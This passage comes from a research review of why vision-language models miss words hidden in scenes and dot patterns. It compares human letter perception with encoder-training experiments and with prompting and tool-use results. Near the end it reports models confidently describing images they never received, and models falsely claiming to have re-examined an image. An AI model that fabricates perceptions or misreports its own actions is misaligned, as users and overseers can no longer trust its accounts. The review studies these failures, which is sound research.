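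Two other results count against this explanation. LLaVA-1.5 produces 576 vectors from a picture of any size. Enlarging a tiny picture should make neighbouring vectors more alike, yet the model improved as much as most of the others. Redundancy alone evidently does not prevent reading, since Qwen3-VL-235B read 95.3% of the large characters printed in black on a white page, which also contains large areas of identical patches.

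Li and colleagues suggest removing the redundant vectors from a full-size picture instead of shrinking the picture. That would be the right experiment because it changes the vectors without changing the picture, but they did not report doing it.

### The frequencies that people use

Fine detail also distracts people at first. Tu and colleagues observed that their participants' attention went to the background before they squinted or moved back. Experiments on human vision help explain why those two actions work.

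People identify letters from a narrow band of spatial frequencies. Researchers usually give the band's position in cycles per letter, the number of times a wave repeats across one letter. Chung, Legge and Tjan (2002), in *Spatial frequency characteristics of letter identification in central and peripheral vision*, put it at 1 to 3 cycles per letter, based on earlier studies. Solomon and Pelli (1994), in *The visual filter mediating letter identification*, found that people identify letters with the same visual filter they use to detect plain stripes, although naming a letter is much more complex.

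People need surprisingly little detail to recognize a letter. *Higher contrast requirements for recognizing low pass–filtered letters* (Kwon and Legge, 2013) reports that people still name single letters, out of 26, with 80% accuracy when a blur removes everything above 0.9 cycles per letter. SMSP's strongest setting leaves the same amount of detail in a 150-pixel character. When Qwen3-VL-8B received only the original image and the version filtered at this setting, it read 47.0% of the small strings, hardly more than without any processing. But a small string can have eight characters, and a person who gets each one right 80% of the time would read all eight correctly only about 17% of the time. This setting removes too much detail from small text for people as well as models.

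The best setting for large characters leaves 3.6 cycles, slightly above the range that people use. SMSP therefore gives the model roughly the part of the picture that human vision selects by itself.

The frequency band people use to identify a letter shifts with the letter's size. *Letter identification is not scale invariant!* (1997) reports that, in measurements on several alphabets, including Chinese, the frequency people use grows only as the 2/3 power of the density of a letter's lines. When a letter doubles in size, its lines are half as dense, so the frequency in cycles per degree of visual angle falls to 63% of its earlier value (2^(−2/3)). The letter is also twice as wide, so the number of cycles per letter rises by a factor of 2 × 0.63 = 1.26. As letters get larger, people rely more on their edges and less on their overall shape.

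Hall, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of luminance noise on the object frequencies mediating letter identification*, found the same shift toward edges in three observers, all co-authors. For letters of one moderate size, the band of frequencies used to identify them was centred on 2.6 cycles per letter on a plain background and 2.2 in random noise. But for the largest letters, noise raised the centre by a factor of 1.75. They attribute this to coarse grain in the noise covering the letters' coarse features.

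Stepping back makes the background too fine to see. It also makes the letter smaller on the retina, which shifts the viewer toward the letter's coarse shape. The 2/3 rule predicts that people use less than half as many cycles per letter at ten times the distance. A model that reads a character better in a smaller image resembles people in this respect, but it needs a program to shrink the image.

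*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) compared how well 14 people and 76 image classifiers recognised objects in noisy photographs. The photographs were greyscale and low-contrast, and came from 16 categories. The researchers added noise in one of seven frequency bands, each an octave wide, so that its upper frequency was twice its lower one. For each band, they measured how much noise it took to reduce accuracy to 50%. If a little noise in a band greatly reduces accuracy, the person or classifier relies on that band.

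People relied on a band of spatial frequencies 1.00 octave wide, meaning that its highest frequency was twice its lowest. The networks' bands ranged from 2.30 octaves (a factor of about 5) for a vision transformer to 5.98 octaves (a factor of about 63) for a network trained to resist adversarial attacks. Noise that people can ignore therefore harms the networks, which fits the idea that irrelevant detail interferes with recognition. Networks with narrower bands also tended to classify more by shape than by texture.

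The study gives less support to a bias specifically toward high frequencies. Subramanian and colleagues found that the networks were sensitive to noise at both lower and higher frequencies than people are, in a band centred on the low side. None of the 76 networks was a vision-language model. Subramanian and colleagues also caution that adding noise at some frequencies affects people differently from removing those frequencies from the image, so a band measured with noise may not predict the effect of a filter such as SMSP.

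Even a wide band would not explain every failure on IlluChar. Three cycles across a 600-pixel letter correspond to 5 cycles across a 1000-pixel image. Stripes that repeat 250 times across that image are 5.6 octaves higher. If the widest band in the study were centred on the letter's frequency, it would reach about 3 octaves up, to 40 cycles. That range covers windows, branches and other fairly coarse parts of a scene, but not the stripes.

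## Whether the vision encoder or the language model loses the pattern

For hidden words, most of the evidence suggests that the vision encoder loses the pattern. Qwen2.5-VL-7B read none of the hidden words in one set of scenes. It still read none after researchers trained its language model on such pictures, but it read 86.7% after they trained its vision encoder instead. This result does not extend to all visual tasks, because on some others the encoder's output contains the answer and the language model fails to use it.

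### What each explanation predicts

The encoder might turn the beach picture into vectors that carry no usable trace of the letters, or the vectors might carry the letters and the language model might ignore them. The two explanations make different predictions:

| Test | If the encoder loses the pattern | If the language model ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Train a simple classifier on the encoder's output | It fails | It finds the pattern |
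| Give hints or ask for longer reasoning | No help | May help |
| Train only the language model | No help | Helps |
| Train only the encoder | Helps | May also help |

In the last row, improvement after encoder training does not prove that the untrained encoder lost the word. The encoder may have kept a faint trace, which training then made strong enough for the language model to detect. Training only the language model is more informative, because a trained language model should detect a trace that is easy to find.

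Losing a pattern is also a matter of degree. The encoder's vectors might contain the letters in a form that only a large, heavily trained network could decode. In practice, the encoder has lost a pattern if reasonable training of the later parts of the model cannot recover it.

### The Turing Eye Test

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Position: Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision*, first released as *Pixels, Patterns, but No Poetry*. Their benchmark, the Turing Eye Test, has four sets of images. HiddenText contains 150 scenes whose parts form words, and ColorBlind contains 150 Ishihara-style plates of coloured dots. The other two sets, 150 distorted 3D characters and 40 fused Chinese characters, have nothing hidden in a background.

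None of the 15 models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1, got any HiddenText image right on the first attempt. With 32 attempts per image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got one image right and the other 14 got none.

Gao and colleagues then trained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these tasks, keeping the rest of the model fixed. The table shows first-attempt accuracy in percent.

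| Part trained | Hidden words in scenes | Distorted 3D characters | Coloured dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Connector | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Vision encoder | 86.7 | 94.0 | 87.3 |
| Encoder and connector | 82.0 | 95.3 | 99.3 |
| Whole model | 90.0 | 95.3 | 77.3 |

Training the language model did not help with these images. To check whether the training itself was poor, Gao and colleagues trained the same parts on three ordinary benchmarks, which cover printed text, geometry problems and simple rendered objects. Training on these benchmarks progressed at a similar rate whichever part they trained, so training the language model worked in general.

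A little information about the coloured dots may have reached the language model. After language-model training, it answered 14.0% of the plates correctly at least once in 32 attempts, up from 1.3%. It may also have learned which answers were common and guessed some plates correctly.

The paper's theory gives the connector a larger role than the experiment supports. It compares the ideal representation of an image for a task with the one that can be recovered from what the language model receives, and splits the distance between them into two parts:

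total loss ≤ encoding gap + projection gap

The encoding gap is the distance from the ideal representation to the encoder's output. The projection gap is the information lost when the connector converts that output for the language model. Gao and colleagues argue that the projection gap cannot be zero for fine spatial detail, because the connector gives nearly the same vectors to pictures with the same meaning but different geometry.

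Training the encoder while the connector stayed frozen raised the model's score on hidden words from near zero to 86.7%, and training the connector alone brought no improvement. These results suggest that the connector was not the main obstacle. It could still play some part, because the trained encoder may have learned to represent the letters in a form that survives the connector.

Gao and colleagues also report that the gains did not carry over to tasks with a different visual style. They suspect that the encoder memorised patterns specific to each task. Training thus taught it to find letters in one kind of picture, but not to see hidden shapes in general.

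### Training the encoder on CamHarmTI

Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment for their CamHarmTI paper. They trained only the vision encoders of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, on 500 examples of each of the three kinds of hidden word. The table shows the percentage of words each model read.

| Model and type of word | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, made by the scene | 0.51 | 89.33 | 88.82 |
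| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, made by darkening | 4.88 | 76.40 | 71.52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, made of objects | 70.44 | 97.75 | 27.31 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, made by the scene | 2.06 | 68.13 | 66.07 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, made by darkening | 4.64 | 58.24 | 53.60 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, made of objects | 54.12 | 82.42 | 28.30 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B gains 62.55 points on average, and almost 89 points on words made by the scene. The paper's abstract lists the model's gain as 55.94%, but that is the average of all six gains in the table.

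The scores before and after training probably come from different test sets. Qwen's earlier percentages are consistent with a test set of 389 posts and its later ones with 178, perhaps because the researchers removed the training examples. Using different posts could shift the scores by some points, but it could not explain the rise from 0.5% to 89%. The same hidden words may also appear in both the training and test pictures, which would make the task easier, so a stricter test would use only words that did not appear in training.

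Qwen also became better at judging whether a post was harmful. On posts with words made by the scene, its accuracy rose from 30.85% to 87.64%, although its language model had not changed. The language model could evidently combine the hidden word with the visible sentence once the encoder supplied the word in a usable form. Scores on MM-Vet, a general benchmark, stayed roughly the same, so the training did not noticeably damage ordinary vision.

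Li and colleagues next divided Qwen's encoder into early, middle and late layers and trained one group at a time. Training the early layers worked almost as well as training the whole encoder, and much better than training the middle or late layers. For words made of objects, which the model could already mostly read, the choice of layers made little difference.

The abstract calls this analysis "layer-wise probing", but the researchers trained the layers themselves, whereas a probe is normally a small classifier that reads a layer's output without changing the model. Training the early layers may have worked best simply because every later layer depends on them. The weaker results from training the late layers are stronger evidence of where the pattern is lost, because that training should have worked nearly as well if the early layers had passed the letters on in an accessible form.

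Heat maps of the encoder are consistent with the same explanation. They show that after training, activity in the early layers spread from small areas to much more of the image.

### A small network that learned the task

In *HueManity*, Grover, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2025) took a different approach to the question by training a separate, conventional image network. Their benchmark contains 83,850 images in which coloured dots form two characters. In the easier task, the characters are a number from 10 to 99. The harder task mixes digits with upper-case and lower-case letters, which gives 3,364 possible answers.

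| Reader | Numbers, plain | Numbers, dots | Mixed characters, plain | Mixed characters, dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 99.4 | not tested | 93.3 |
| ResNet-50, trained for the task | not tested | 96.5 | not tested | 94.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 33.6 | 80.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 19.0 | 72.4 | 0.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 96.6 | 7.8 | 27.1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 0.4 | 82.2 | 0 |

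ResNet-50 learned to read the characters from only 2,000 images, so the pixels contain enough information to identify them. But it worked directly from the pixels rather than from the output of a vision-language model's encoder, so the information could still be lost at any later stage, whether in the encoder or in the language model.

The comparison is also between a network trained for the task and general models that were not. Grover and colleagues conclude that the vision-language models probably have architectural limitations. As evidence, they report that they trained Gemma 3 4B on 500 of the dot images and it still read none of them. Its accuracy on plain characters also fell from 80% to 0%, and it gave two-character answers unrelated to the picture.

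That attempt was small. Gemma went through its 500 images three times (1,500 presentations), while ResNet-50 went through 2,000 images 30 times (60,000 presentations). After encoder training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 87.3% on similar plates in the Turing Eye Test, so the general design of these models does not prevent them from learning the task.

### Tasks on which the language model is at fault

In *Hidden in plain sight: VLMs overlook their visual representations*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion on other tasks. The paper is unrelated to the IllusionBench study by Hemmat and colleagues, despite the similar title. Fu and colleagues used four existing models, each joining a different encoder to the same language model, Vicuna. The models' developers had trained only the connector and left the encoders unchanged, so Fu and colleagues could compare what each encoder's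 output contained with what the full model answered.

In one task, for example, the model sees one picture with a marked point and another with four points labelled A to D, and must choose the point that matches the marked one. To test the encoder directly, the researchers compared its vector at the marked point with its vectors at the four candidates and picked the most similar.

The table gives the results for SigLIP, the predecessor of the encoder that Qwen3-VL's developers started from. The last column shows the full model's score on a blank image.

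| Task | Encoder read directly (%) | Full model (%) | Blank image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say which of two objects is nearer | 84.0 | 66.3 | 61.2 |
| Match a painting's style | 74.4 | 42.7 | 42.8 |
| Find the same point in another view | 63.2 | 24.6 | 24.0 |
| Pick the picture with a different object | 58.7 | 32.0 | 30.7 |
| Match the same part of two similar objects | 39.1 | 30.4 | 31.5 |
| Match parts that have the same function | 24.8 | 14.7 | 16.0 |

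In most of these tasks, the encoder's output contains useful information, but the full model does hardly better than with a blank image. In the last task, however, this method could not detect any useful information in SigLIP's vectors, since 24.8% is about what guessing among four points would give.

Fu and colleagues also measured the image vectors at successive points in the connector and the language model. The useful information mostly remained available through to the end. They then trained each part of the model separately on 5,000 examples per task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Training the language model helped most, which is the reverse of the result in the Turing Eye Test.

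The tasks probably explain the difference. None of the six requires a model to assemble a letter from dozens of patches that each show something else. In the point-matching tasks, a few individual patches already contain the necessary information, and the hard part is finding and comparing them. When the researchers read the encoder directly, they supplied the positions of the points and the rule for comparing them, but the full model had to work out both from the question and the labels. After training, the language model attended more to the labelled points, so it probably learned, in part, where to look.

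Two other papers suggest that encoders often supply more information than language models use. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, improved the accuracy of LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models without further training by highlighting the image regions their deeper layers already attended to. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, found that CLIP's output gives the language model semantic information in a form it can readily use. Both results concern what a picture plainly shows, so they may not extend to hidden words, which a plain description leaves out.

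The same direct reading would help settle the question for hidden patterns. Researchers could pass IlluChar's pictures through Qwen3-VL's unchanged encoder, train a small classifier on the resulting vectors and test it on characters in new scenes. If the classifier named most of them, the language model would be failing to use information it had received. If it scored near chance but succeeded with characters on a white background, the encoder would be losing the pattern. Larger Gemma 3 models did better on restyled faces with the same frozen encoder, which suggests that the answer may differ between a face that keeps its layout and a word spread across a scene.

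### Answers without an image

Language models can convincingly describe images they never received. In *Mirage*, a Stanford University study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images in 20 subject areas without attaching any images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants confidently described visual details in more than 60% of cases on average. With added instructions of the kind common in benchmarks, most models did so in 90 to 100% of cases.

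Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

The models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average without images. This mirage score is calculated in the same way as retention and has the same weakness of counting lucky guesses. On a test with four options per question, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses without them would have a mirage score of 31%. However, guessing cannot explain most of the 70 to 80%. When the researchers told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell markedly, so the models do more than pick an option at random when they act as if an image were there.

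A text-only model with 3 billion parameters was trained on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. It outperformed the leading vision-language models on new questions from the same benchmark and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model could evidently predict many answers from the wording of the questions and the structure of the benchmark.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) suggests that training does little to make a model use the image when the question alone usually predicts the answer, because a model that ignores the image makes almost as few training errors as one that uses it. For 46.1% of the questions across the paper's ten subject areas, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. The benefit of having the image ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points, depending on the area.

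These findings show that a high benchmark score can come largely from text, but not which part of the model loses a hidden word. The question "What word is hidden here?" contains no clue to the answer, so a model that relied on text alone would fail. The training argument also applies to the encoder. Captions of beach pictures describe the beach, so when developers train the encoder together with the language model, training rewards the encoder for preserving a hidden word no more than it rewards the language model for reporting one.

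*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found a similar reliance on expectation when models were shown images of classic illusions. Many gave the same answer even after the image was edited to make a different answer correct.

### Hints, worked examples and longer reasoning

Changing the prompt has barely helped models recognize hidden content. Li and colleagues tried hints, zoom instructions and worked examples on HC-Bench, but nearly all scores stayed close to zero.

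The step-by-step prompt about squinting that Tu and colleagues used on IlluChar achieved little more. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 16.7% to 17.5% on noise backgrounds, or about 20 more images out of 2,560, and from 3.8% to 3.9% in scenes, or one more image. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on small strings on noise fell from 74.4% to 68.9%.

Worked examples sometimes lowered accuracy. In HueManity, GPT-4.1 mini read 19% of the numbers without examples, 9% with three and 6% with five, while GPT-4.1 stayed between 31% and 35%. Gao and colleagues gave three examples to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ByteDance's Seed-1.6, and none read a HiddenText image on the first attempt. But Gemini improved on the fused Chinese characters, from one correct answer out of 40 to three.

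CamHarmTI's results with worked examples are usable for only one of three models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. As described earlier, the examples hardly changed its results on words formed by the scene. For LLaVA-1.5-13B and Gemma 3 27B, all six published scores are identical with and without examples, to two decimal places. This is more likely an error in the table or the experiment than a real result.

Models trained to reason at length did no better. In the Turing Eye Test, the ordinary and "thinking" versions of Kimi-VL-A3B both read none of the hidden words. OpenAI's o1 and the reasoning model QVQ-72B also read none. Gao and colleagues gave models 32 attempts, but with a setting that makes answers vary little, so many of the attempts were probably near-copies of each other rather than different lines of reasoning.

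The encoder explanation predicts all these failures, since reasoning cannot recover a word that never reached the language model. But they are weaker evidence than the training experiments, because a language model that had never learned to use a faint trace of a word might not learn to do so from a prompt either.

Most of these tests used models from 2025. On Scale AI's October 2026 benchmark, *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% and people scored 93.1%. The benchmark tests whether models pick up implicit cues in scenes rather than hidden patterns, so it does not show how much of a camouflaged word Astra's encoder preserves.

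### Models that can edit the image themselves

Some models can call software to crop, enlarge or otherwise process an image while answering. Gao and colleagues argue that such tools do not solve the underlying problem, because the model still reasons in text about whatever the tool returns.

For hidden words, that objection matters less than it seems. Models that failed on HC-Bench could read nearly every item in shrunken copies of the pictures, and a tool could do the shrinking. A model with such a tool could read the words with its existing encoder, but it would have to choose the right operation.

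A model can choose the wrong way to transform an image, as one response in the Turing Eye Test shows. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a castle scene containing a hidden word. It wrote that it had searched the image and "its cropped versions" for lettering on flags, banners and walls, found none, and answered "castle". Cropping and enlarging help with a small sign in a photograph, but they spread a large hidden letter over even more patches and cut part of it off. Shrinking or blurring the whole picture would have been more likely to reveal the word.

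The model's account of its own search may not be accurate either. *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites research in which models claimed to have re-examined an image when they had not. A test of tool use should therefore record which operations the software performed.

Such a test should also vary how much information the prompt includes about the hidden content. Gemini looked only for ordinary lettering in the castle image, even though the question mentioned that there was a word to find. A model that checks social media posts would get no such warning, so it would have to shrink or blur ordinary-looking pictures routinely.
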